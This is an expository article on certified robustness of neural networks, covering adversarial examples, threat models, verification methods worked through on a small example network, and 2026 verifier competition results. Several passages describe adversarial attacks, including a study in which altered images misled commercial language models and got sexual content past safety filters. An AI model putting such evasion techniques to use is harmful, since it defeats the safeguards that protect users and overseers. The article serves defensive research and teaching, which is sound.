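# Certified robustness of neural networks for modelling attackers and explaining decisions

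## What a robustness certificate proves, and its two uses

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's decision stays the same under every change, within stated limits, to its input or training data. Security researchers developed these proofs because changes too small for a person to notice can overturn the decisions of otherwise accurate networks, and because defences without proofs kept failing. Researchers who want to explain individual decisions use the same proofs to find which parts of an input were enough to determine the decision. The two groups can run the same software, but they differ in which parts of the input they allow to change.

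### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might classify photographs by the animal they show, with classes such as "cat" and "dog". A photograph is stored as a list of pixel brightness values, and each value is a *feature*. A neural network classifier uses the features to compute a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin is zero, two classes tie. If a change to the input makes the margin of the originally predicted class negative, the decision changes.

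The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a simple function. This function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(2) is 2 and ReLU(−3) is 0. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little until the network picks the right class for most of a large collection of labelled examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so we can't simply look up how the network behaves on inputs outside that collection.

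Call the following the example network. It has three features, two ReLU units and two classes, A and B, and its margin in favour of class A is

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₃) − 0.5

The class is A when m is positive and B when m is negative. The features can take any value. At the input (1, 1, 0.5), the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0.5, so m = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the class is A.

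If x₂ and x₃ each fall by 0.6 and x₁ stays the same, the first unit outputs 1.4 and the second outputs 1.1. The value of m falls to −0.2, which changes the decision to B.

### Adversarial examples, and why tested defences failed

If the right answer was still A, the altered input (1, 0.4, −0.1) is an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. A shift of 0.6 is large for this three-feature network, but the change to an image can be very small. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change that most increased a network's error and found that a barely perceptible one could make it misclassify an image. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard-camera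 picture in which turning one pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes much of the effect to the number of features. If a score is a weighted sum of n features whose weights have average size w, shifting every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by ε × w × n. With 100,000 features, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the score moves by 7, although no single feature has changed noticeably. A shift of 0.007 per feature, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change how GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, classified a picture. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so adversarial examples seldom occur by accident, and a network can do well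 on noisy test images and still be easy to attack.

Researchers responded with defences and tested each one by running the attacks they knew. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences without proofs from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Attacks of that period followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the damaging inputs. The three researchers used approximate gradients to break six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's own paper had set.

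Researchers kept breaking defences even after testing improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen more defences whose designers had already tried attacks tailored to them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images using a 2016 attack method and only publicly available models. The images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. Attacks that disguised a person's identity or got sexual content past filters succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models.

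Adversarial training, which feeds attacked inputs to the network during training, has held up better. In the 2018 re-examination, a network trained this way still classified 47% of attacked test images correctly. But that result covers only the attacks that were tried, and a stronger attack could lower the figure. Testing a finite list of attacks cannot prove a network robust because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

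### Certificates and verifiers

A certificate deals with all the attacks at once by leaving the attack method out of the question. Its starting point is a *perturbation set*, written C(x), which contains every altered input x′ that the attacker could produce from the original input x. The usual choice is every x′ in which no feature differs from its original value by more than a *radius* ε. If f(x) stands for the class that the network assigns to x, the certificate is a proof that

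for every x′ in C(x): f(x′) = f(x)

C(x) normally contains infinitely many inputs, or at least far too many to test one by one, so a proof needs another method. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) formulates the task as a minimisation problem in which the goal is to find the smallest lead over each rival class anywhere in C(x). If all of these minimum leads are positive, no attack within the set can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

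For the example network a pencil is enough. Take ε = 0.4. Lowering x₂ or x₃ can never raise m, so the worst case has x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.1. With those values both units have positive inputs wherever x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and x₁ cancels out:

m = (x₁ + 0.6) − (x₁ − 0.1) − 0.5 = 0.2

The margin is at least 0.2 throughout the set, so the network assigns class A to every input in it. The same steps give a smallest margin of 1 − 2ε for any radius ε up to 1, so the decision is provably stable at every radius below 0.5 and reaches a tie at exactly 0.5.

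Networks in practical use can have hundreds of thousands of ReLU units, so a program constructs the proof, either by bounding the outputs and splitting the problem into cases or by using random noise or a known limit on the network's sensitivity. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation set and returns "proved", "counterexample found" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never returns "proved" when a counterexample exists, and *complete* if, given enough time, it never returns "unknown".

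A verifier must be sound, because an unsound one can report "proved" when the claim is false. Completeness is desirable but can take too much computing time. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Thinking* that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Users therefore set time limits, and even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when its time runs out, as De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) note in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. An "unknown" is not evidence of weakness, since the decision may be stable but need more time to prove than the limit allows.

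"Sound" and "complete" have slightly different meanings when applied to a radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) defines a certified radius as sound if the class is constant within it, and complete if no larger radius is sound. For the example network, a radius of 0.3 is sound but well below the largest possible. Most certificates for real networks are also sound but give a radius smaller than the distance at which the decision changes.

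A network without a certificate may still be robust. Brau and colleagues use two examples to distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network trained heavily on altered data may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A classifier that is a single weighted sum is trivial to certify, because a short formula gives an input's distance from the point where the decision changes, but that distance may be tiny.

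### Two questions for one verifier

De Palma and colleagues write a query to a verifier as four items: the input x, the set of features that may vary, the radius ε and the network f. All other features keep their original values. The two uses differ in which features may vary.

A defender lets every feature vary to find out how far the decision holds. If the verifier returns "proved" at radius ε, no attack of that size can change the decision, and the defender can raise ε until the proof fails. Someone explaining a decision fixes some features and checks whether varying the rest can change it. If the verifier returns "proved", the fixed features form a *sufficient explanation*, meaning their values guarantee the decision while the others vary within the radius. If it returns a counterexample, the free features form a *contrastive explanation*, a set that can change the decision when only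 they vary.

At ε = 0.6, three queries on the example network come out as follows.

| Purpose | Held fixed | Free to vary by up to 0.6 | Smallest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | nothing | x₁, x₂, x₃ | −0.2 | counterexample found |
| Explanation | x₂ | x₁, x₃ | 0.4 | proved |
| Explanation | x₁ | x₂, x₃ | −0.2 | counterexample found |

The defender learns that an attack within this radius can change the decision. Someone seeking an explanation learns that x₂ = 1 alone guarantees class A and that x₁ = 1 alone does not, even though x₁ feeds into both units and x₂ into only one. This would be hard to guess from a glance at the formula.

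The radius matters as much to the explanation as to the defence. With x₂ held at 1, lowering x₃ to −0.6 produces class B, so x₂ is sufficient only for radii below 1. Many earlier formal explanations had no radius and let the free features take any value. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, noted that such methods had worked only on networks with a few tens of ReLU units. Including a radius in the definition turns each step of the search for an explanation into an ordinary robustness query. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) had already defined explanations this way for image networks, building on earlier work with text. The number of queries in Huang and Marques-Silva's method is at most proportional to the number of features, and any improvement in verifiers makes the method faster.

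However, the defender and the person seeking an explanation want different things from the same result. Wu and colleagues observe that if the decision is stable even when every feature varies, the explanation is empty because no feature needs to stay fixed, and only a larger radius can give an informative answer. For the example network, this happens at every radius below 0.5. A counterexample is bad for the defender but useful in an explanation, because it shows a nearby input that the network would have classified differently.

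### Stability is not correctness

The formula for a certificate compares the network's output at x′ with its output at x, and doesn't include the true class of x. A network that is wrong at x can therefore have a valid certificate there, which proves that it stays wrong throughout the set. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is useless even though every one of its decisions has a certificate.

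Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) give a less artificial example in *Breaking certified defenses*. They altered a photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, so that it still looked natural but differed from the original by more than the certified radius. A classifier with certificates then mislabelled the altered photograph and issued a certificate of radius 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The larger certificate was true, since the classifier gave the same wrong label to everything within 0.24 of the altered photograph. A user who took a large radius as a sign of a correct label would have trusted the wrong answer more than the right one. How much this harms a defender depends on how the surrounding system uses certificates.

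A certificate can also go wrong, in a sense, when the original decision is right, if the perturbation set is so wide that the true class changes inside it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a proof of correct, stable decisions for 87% of test images at ε = 0.4. They then redrew digits by hand, within that limit, until people read them as other digits. The classifier agreed with the human readers on only 12% of these images because it kept to the original digit, as the proof had guaranteed.

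Some definitions, such as Kwiatkowska and Zhang's, require the network to give the true class everywhere in the set, not just an unchanged one. Checking this needs a label, which is available for test data but generally not for the inputs a network receives in use. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a given radius. This measures performance over a test set and does not show whether a particular new decision is right.

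The same limit applies to explanations. The procedure of Wu and colleagues explains whatever class the network predicts, whether or not it is correct. If the network misreads a digit, the procedure returns the pixels that were sufficient for the wrong prediction. This can help an engineer find the fault, but it can mislead a reader who takes proof of sufficiency as proof that the prediction was correct.

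## Describing an attacker as a set of permitted changes

A certificate holds only inside its perturbation set, so a defender has to choose a set that matches the attackers they expect. The defender starts with a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Expressing the threat model mathematically makes part of it exact and leaves out the rest.

### The parts of a threat model

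A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. The goal may be to disable a system, make it give wrong answers or extract private information. Capability here means the attacker's point of access, which may be the training data or its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at the time of use, or only the ability to send queries. Knowledge ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to *black-box*, where they can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A usable threat model also needs a *budget*, a limit on how much the attacker can change.

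A certificate must specify what the attacker can change and by how much, because together these determine the perturbation set. The set contains altered inputs if the attacker can change inputs, or altered training sets, which require different proofs, if they can tamper with training data.

The attacker's goal matters less than the permitted changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong class, from an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class. A proof that no permitted change alters the class rules out both, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants to steal training data or slow the system down.

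A certificate covers every input in the set, however the attacker finds it, so the description need not specify what the attacker knows. The certificate holds against an attacker who has every weight of the network and unlimited computing time and, as the online guide *Threat Models in Neural Network Verification* points out, against anyone who knows less. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, trace the assumption of full knowledge to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping a design secret. The drawback is that a defender gets no credit for real secrecy, since a single counterexample prevents a certificate even if no black-box attacker would ever find it.

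The defender finishes the network first, and the attacker may then study it before acting. A certificate applies only to that finished network, not to a retrained version.

### Balls around an input

Most perturbation sets are balls, containing every x′ within distance ε of x. The shape of the ball depends on the *norm*, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Let d be the number of features and δᵢ the change to feature i. Four norms are common, though L0 is not strictly a norm.

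| Norm | Size of a change | An attacker it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest absolute δᵢ | someone uploading a picture past an automatic filter, who can retouch every pixel slightly |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of the δᵢ² | someone hiding a command to a voice assistant in a recording, who must keep the added sound quiet overall |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute δᵢ | a loan applicant misstating figures on a form, whose risk grows with the total misstatement |
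| L0 | the number of δᵢ that are not zero | a spammer who can replace a few words with any others |

The L∞ ball is a box, so it is the easiest set to write down and the usual one in tests of verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes L∞ problems for small image transformers with ε = 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Other problems in the competition use a network with 138 million parameters and let the attacker change anywhere from one pixel to the whole image.

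L0 sets are much harder to handle. An attacker who may rewrite any 10 pixels of a 32 × 32 image has about 3 × 10²³ choices of which pixels to rewrite. The set is also not convex, so the average of two permitted images may not be permitted. If one image changes ten pixels and another changes ten different ones, their average changes twenty. Methods that bound a whole region at once generally rely on convexity, and few verifiers support L0 directly.

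### Patches, movements and rewordings

A sticker on a road sign changes one small area completely and leaves the rest alone. The corresponding set contains every image that equals x outside a window of fixed size, which can be anywhere in the image. This set is far easier to handle than the L0 one, because a 5 × 5 patch fits into a 32 × 32 image in only 784 positions and each position gives an ordinary box. Researchers have carried out roughly this kind of attack with real objects. NIST describes black and white stickers that misled a road sign classifier, and printed spectacle frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or pass as someone else.

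Rotation and camera movement work differently, because one number can describe a change to almost every pixel. For rotation, the set contains the images R(x, θ) for all angles θ up to a limit, where R(x, θ) is the image x rotated by θ. Gilmer and colleagues describe a realistic attacker, a pirate who rebroadcasts a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture, or films a television screen, to get past a copyright detector. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they tolerate obvious changes. Norm balls describe such an attacker poorly, because even a barely visible shift of one pixel changes a pixel's value by its full range wherever black meets white. Cullen and colleagues therefore warn that certificates for norm balls are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

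The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 requires proofs about a robot's camera that moves along one axis or turns about another. Its designers used a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to compute what the camera would see, and gave verifiers a lower and an upper bound for each pixel over the whole movement. These bounds form a box that also contains many pictures no camera position would produce. A proof for the box therefore covers the movement, but a counterexample need not be a real view. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, so the proofs don't cover the much larger movement caused by someone knocking the camera.

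With text, the attacker chooses from a list instead of a continuous range. A spammer, for example, might misspell the words that a filter looks for. If each word in a 20-word message has four substitutes, there are 5²⁰ versions of the message, or about 95 trillion. The safeNLP benchmark in the same competition avoids enumerating them. Its designers generated rewordings of a sentence, some of them with a language model, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and used the smallest box around those lists as the perturbation set. A rewording they did not generate may lie outside the box, and the proof would then not apply to it.

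Some changes, such as a different style of handwriting, have no convenient formula. A *generative model*, a network that produces images, can define the perturbation set for these changes. Given an image x and a short list of control numbers z, it outputs an altered image G(x, z), and the set contains the outputs for all z within a given radius of some central value. The distribution-shift benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 does this for slanted handwritten digits. It joins the generator to the classifier to form a single network whose input is z, so a verifier can analyse a simple ball of z values rather than a complicated set of images. The proof covers only the digits that the generator produces from this ball, which may not include all the slanted digits people write.

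### Carrying a certificate from one norm to another

A defender may hold a certificate in one norm and face an attacker whose budget is in another. For norms from L1 upwards, a simple rule gives the radius that is still safe. A certificate of radius r in Lp covers changes in Lq up to

- r, if q is below p
- r × d^(1/q − 1/p), if q is above p

The first line holds because a change's size in a lower norm is always at least its size in a higher norm. If its L1 size is at most r, its L2 size is too. The second line accounts for changes spread across many features. If every feature shifts by t, the L∞ size is t, but the L2 size is t√d. To keep the L2 size within r, t can be at most r/√d, which the formula gives for p = 2 and q = ∞.

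The loss is large for images. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. With features scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers an L∞ change of only 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. The largest image network in VNN-COMP 2026 takes 150,528 features, so the same certificate would cover a change of about 0.33/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

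The example network shows how much of this loss comes from the conversion itself. Near the input (1, 1, 0.5), its margin simplifies to x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, and the tie found earlier occurs when x₂ and x₃ each fall by 0.5. No tie is closer in any of the three norms, so the exact radius in each norm is the size of that change, which is 0.5 in L∞, √0.5 ≈ 0.707 in L2 and 1 in L1. The table shows what a defender could claim from a certificate in only one norm.

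| Certificate held | Safe in L∞ | Safe in L2 | Safe in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2, radius 0.707 | 0.408 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| L1, radius 1 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 1 |

Every converted radius is sound but smaller than the exact one. The rule has to work for every network, including one in which all three features move the margin in the same direction, whereas here x₁ cancels out. A direct proof in the attacker's own norm can use such facts about the particular network. The rule also gives no useful L0 certificate when features can take any value. In the example network, changing any one feature far enough produces class B.

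*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has this mismatch, with certificates in L2 and an attacker's budget in L∞. On one collection of network traffic, a detector was both correct and certified for 76.2% of samples at an L2 radius of 0.05, and for 69.4% at 0.187, the radius that the paper treats as equivalent to the small L∞ budget. For a second detector, the share fell from 67.5% to 55.0%. The paper warns against describing these figures as full coverage.

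### The dispute over norm balls

By 2018 norm balls dominated research on defences, and Gilmer and colleagues objected that these balls did not describe anyone's real problem. They found well over fifty papers with much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small ball. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found none. A person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Spammers and malware writers build their inputs from scratch, and their only constraint is that the message must get through or the program must work.

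Gilmer and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment on handwritten digits. The best defence of the time had withstood many attacks within an L∞ radius of 0.3. When they ignored that limit and changed only the background of each picture, the digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and caused an error after a median of six tries. Enlarging the L∞ ball would not have fixed this, because a ball large enough to contain the altered pictures also contains pictures of other digits.

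Later evidence about real attackers mostly supports the critics. NIST recounts a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. The phishing study counts against small norm balls, since cropping and masking usually take an image far outside them, but the finding about gradients does not weaken the case for certificates.

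The argument for norm balls is that they make robustness easier to measure. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to establish them as a test, intended a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If the ball is small enough, every image in it keeps the label of the original, so nobody has to inspect the altered images. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness within a ball a necessary but not sufficient condition that let researchers compare methods numerically. They contrast this with work on language models, where attackers usually face no limit and results are much harder to compare. Schwinn and colleagues describe norm limits as "tractable but incomplete", and note that an unconstrained attacker can replace one picture with another. Goodfellow hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to realistic ones, but the 2018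 paper he co-wrote with Gilmer reports that they had not.

How accurate the word "necessary" is depends on the application. Someone who can upload any image file can produce every image in a small ball around a picture, so a counterexample there is a real weakness, even though a proof doesn't cover most of what this person could upload. In network traffic, features depend on one another, so many points in a ball correspond to no traffic that could exist. NIST cites two studies in which attack methods designed for images produced such impossible inputs. For a system that processes network traffic, failure within the ball may therefore be harmless. A proof is still valid, and it protects the system if the ball contains everything the attacker can send.

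### Certificates for other sets

Researchers have responded by certifying sets closer to the changes they care about. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that defences against particular changes, such as patches or geometric distortions, tend to exploit properties of that change and do not work against others. In several newer certificates, researchers have therefore tried to define the set from data or language, so that one method can handle many kinds of change.

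*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) keeps a region around x but stretches it. The method finds the examples in the data most similar to x, measures how they vary, and certifies an ellipsoid that is long in directions where they differ a lot and short elsewhere. In a medical X-ray, a long direction might correspond to a slightly larger or smaller lesion. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses a generative model and certifies two sets for each classifier. One is a ball in the space of the generator's control numbers, and the other consists of changes that switch named concepts between present and absent.

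Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, let the user describe the change in words. A vision-language model converts pictures and texts into points on the same high-dimensional sphere and gives a picture the label whose text lies closest. Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane through the centre of the sphere. The method rotates the part of the picture's point that lies in this plane by an angle φ and leaves the rest unchanged. The margin between any two labels then has the form

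A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are known numbers. Solving for zero gives the exact angles at which the label can change. In one example, with the full change scaled to 1, the model kept the label "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then switched to "samosa".

This proof covers a path of points inside the model, and a photograph of a more triangular dumpling might not land on that path. Yang and colleagues can allow for a mismatch of a chosen size, which weakens the certificate, but they did not measure the actual mismatch. They did compare their paths with paths fitted to sequences of real photographs, using the share of each path on which the label stayed the same. The two shares differed by 8 percentage points on average for cars seen from changing viewpoints, and by 27 for aircraft. A certificate that is exact for its own path can therefore be a poor guide to whether the label changes when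 a real aircraft turns.

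## Checking a network by bounding its outputs and splitting cases

When the perturbation set is a box, as in most tests of verifiers, stability depends only on the smallest margin anywhere in the box. Computing this minimum exactly is hard for a large network, so verifiers start with a *lower bound*, a number that the margin provably never falls below. If the lower bound is positive, the decision is stable. If it is negative, the decision may still be stable, because the bound may be well below the true minimum. The best verifiers start with bounds that are fast to compute and split the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose.

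### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation uses the range of each feature to compute a range for each unit in the first layer, then uses those ranges to compute the ranges for the next layer, and so on up to the margin.

Take the example network at the input (1, 1, 0.5) with ε = 0.4. Here x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and x₃ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. It follows that

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.2 and 2.8, and so does the output of the first unit
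- x₁ − x₃ lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so the second unit outputs something between 0 and 1.3
- m is at least 1.2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = −0.6

The true minimum is 0.2, so the decision is stable, but the interval calculation can't prove it. It combines an output of 1.2 from the first unit, which requires x₁ = 0.6, with an output of 1.3 from the second, which requires x₁ = 1.4, and no single input produces both. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this the dependency problem. For any ε up to 1, the intervals give m ≥ 1 − 4ε, which certifies only radii below 0.25, although the decision is stable for all radii below 0.5.

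In a deep network the error grows from layer to layer, because interval bounding treats each layer's inputs as if they could vary independently. Interval bounds are still useful because they take little more computation than running the network twice, and developers can train a network so that its interval bounds are tight.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each unit depends on the features. It does this by replacing ReLUs with straight lines. Let z be the input to a ReLU, and suppose z ranges from l to u over the box. If l is positive, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u is negative, it is 0, so neither case needs an approximation. Only an *unstable* unit, whose input can have either sign, needs one. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its top edge gives the upper bound

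ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

and its two lower edges give ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. To bound the margin from below, CROWN uses a lower line for each unit that raises the margin and the top edge for each unit that reduces it.

At ε = 0.4 the first unit of the example network always has a positive input, so it stays as x₁ + x₂. The second is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 1.3, and its top edge is 0.8125(x₁ − x₃ + 0.3). Substituting both into the margin gives

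m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₃ + 0.3) − 0.5
 = 0.1875x₁ + x₂ + 0.8125x₃ − 0.74375

Every feature has a positive weight, so the right-hand side is smallest when each feature is at its lowest value, (0.6, 0.6, 0.1). There it equals 0.05, which is positive, so the decision is certified. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because x₁ now appears once, with a small net weight, and can't take two values at the same time.

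CROWN works backwards through a deeper network. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, replaces each ReLU with a line, and obtains a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats this until only features are left. It also requires l and u for every hidden unit, which it can compute with the same procedure.

For ε between 0.25 and 1, the linear bound on the example network is 1.25 − 3ε, which certifies radii below about 0.417. At ε = 0.45 the bound is −0.1, so the result is "unknown". The bound is lowest at (0.55, 0.55, 0.05), where the second unit outputs 0.5 but the top edge of its triangle gives 0.7. The true margin there is 0.1, and the excess of 0.2 lowers the bound to −0.1.

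### Optimised bounds

The lower side of the triangle can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, since all of these lines stay below ReLU. CROWN picks α = 0 or α = 1 by a fixed rule, depending on whether l or u is further from zero. Alpha-CROWN instead adjusts α for each unstable unit to raise the final bound, using gradient steps like those used to train a network. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time and still have a proof if the bound is positive.

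The fixed rule can give a loose bound even for a small network. Suppose a network adds ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), where y lies between −1 and 2. The sum equals the absolute value of y, so it is never negative. The fixed rule uses the line y for the first unit and 0 for the second, which gives a lower bound of −1. Using 0 for both gives the exact lower bound, 0.

In the example network, alpha-CROWN has nothing to adjust because the only unstable unit reduces the margin, so its bound uses the triangle's top edge, which is fixed. At ε = 0.45 the triangle itself is too loose, so a proof needs a different method.

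### Splitting into cases

A ReLU is hard to bound only because the sign of its input is unknown. A verifier can therefore consider the two signs separately. At ε = 0.45:

- If x₁ − x₃ ≥ 0, the second unit outputs x₁ − x₃. The margin becomes x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, which is at least 0.55 + 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.1.
- If x₁ − x₃ ≤ 0, the second unit outputs 0. The margin becomes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.55 + 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.6.

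Every input in the box falls under one of the two cases, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the decision is certified. For ε between 0.25 and 1, the same two cases give lower bounds of 1 − 2ε and 1.5 − 2ε. The smaller bound, 1 − 2ε, equals the exact minimum calculated by hand in the first section, so splitting certifies every radius below 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound on m, for ε from 0.25 to 1 | At ε = 0.4 | At ε = 0.45 | Certifies radii below |
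|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | 1.25 − 3ε | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.417 |
| Splitting | 1 − 2ε | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

*Branch and bound* applies this systematically. De Palma and colleagues describe it as a loop over a list of unsolved cases, which initially contains only the original problem.

1. Search for a counterexample, and stop if one turns up.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the case is finished.
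3. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and replace the case with two new ones, one for each sign of the unit's input.

When the list is empty, the verifier returns "proved". At ε = 0.6 it would not return "proved", because the case x₁ − x₃ ≥ 0 has a minimum of −0.2, which the network reaches at (1, 0.4, −0.1), the adversarial example from the first section.

A network with 60 unstable units has 2⁶⁰ combinations of signs, about a billion billion. Branch and bound usually examines far fewer, because a positive bound certifies every combination in its case. Better bounds therefore save time by certifying more cases without further splitting, and a good choice of which unit to split next can matter just as much.

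A verifier can also split the box, for example by halving the range of one feature. This works well for networks with only a few features. For images, which have thousands, De Palma and colleagues note that splitting on ReLUs is more effective. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

Each case has a condition, such as x₁ − x₃ ≥ 0, which an ordinary linear bound doesn't take into account. The bound may therefore be negative only because of points outside the case. Beta-CROWN subtracts β(x₁ − x₃), with β ≥ 0, from the expression it minimises. This never raises the expression inside the case, so the bound remains valid. When β is positive, it raises the expression outside the case, so points there are less likely to give the minimum. The program then adjusts β for each condition in the same way as α. In the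 example network, the lowest point of each case already satisfies its condition, so β = 0 is best.

All of this is simple arithmetic in large batches, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, so a verifier can bound thousands of cases in parallel.

### Exact encodings

An older approach gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In a *mixed-integer linear programme*, a solver minimises a weighted sum subject to linear conditions, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For an unstable unit with input z and output y, a switch t that is either 0 or 1 makes y equal to ReLU(z):

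y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·t, y ≤ z − l·(1 − t)

With t = 1 these conditions force y = z, and with t = 0 they force y = 0. If t can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe exactly the triangle used for linear bounds. At ε = 0.45, the example network needs one switch, and its two settings are the two cases above. *Satisfiability* solvers work with logical conditions instead ("either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0") and search for an input that satisfies them all and changes the decision.

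Both encodings are complete in principle, but the problem remains NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. A ReLU network can represent a logical formula, and finding a counterexample then means solving that formula. Szász and colleagues add that solvers may use shortcuts that break soundness, and that some verifiers first run a bounding method that needs little computation to reduce the number of switches. The winner of the 2026 competition still uses an integer encoding for smaller networks, with l and u computed by alpha-CROWN.

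### What verifiers can solve in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives the best comparison of these methods. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the main track of the 2026 edition had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The time limits add up to 132 hours, a little over two minutes per problem on average. Each team chose from three types of rented computer of similar cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earned 10 points, and an incorrect one lost 150. Answering "unknown" or running out of time earned nothing. The organisers then scaled the scores in each group so that the best tool received 100.

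| Place and tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Solved | Proved | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2. Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3. PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4. NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
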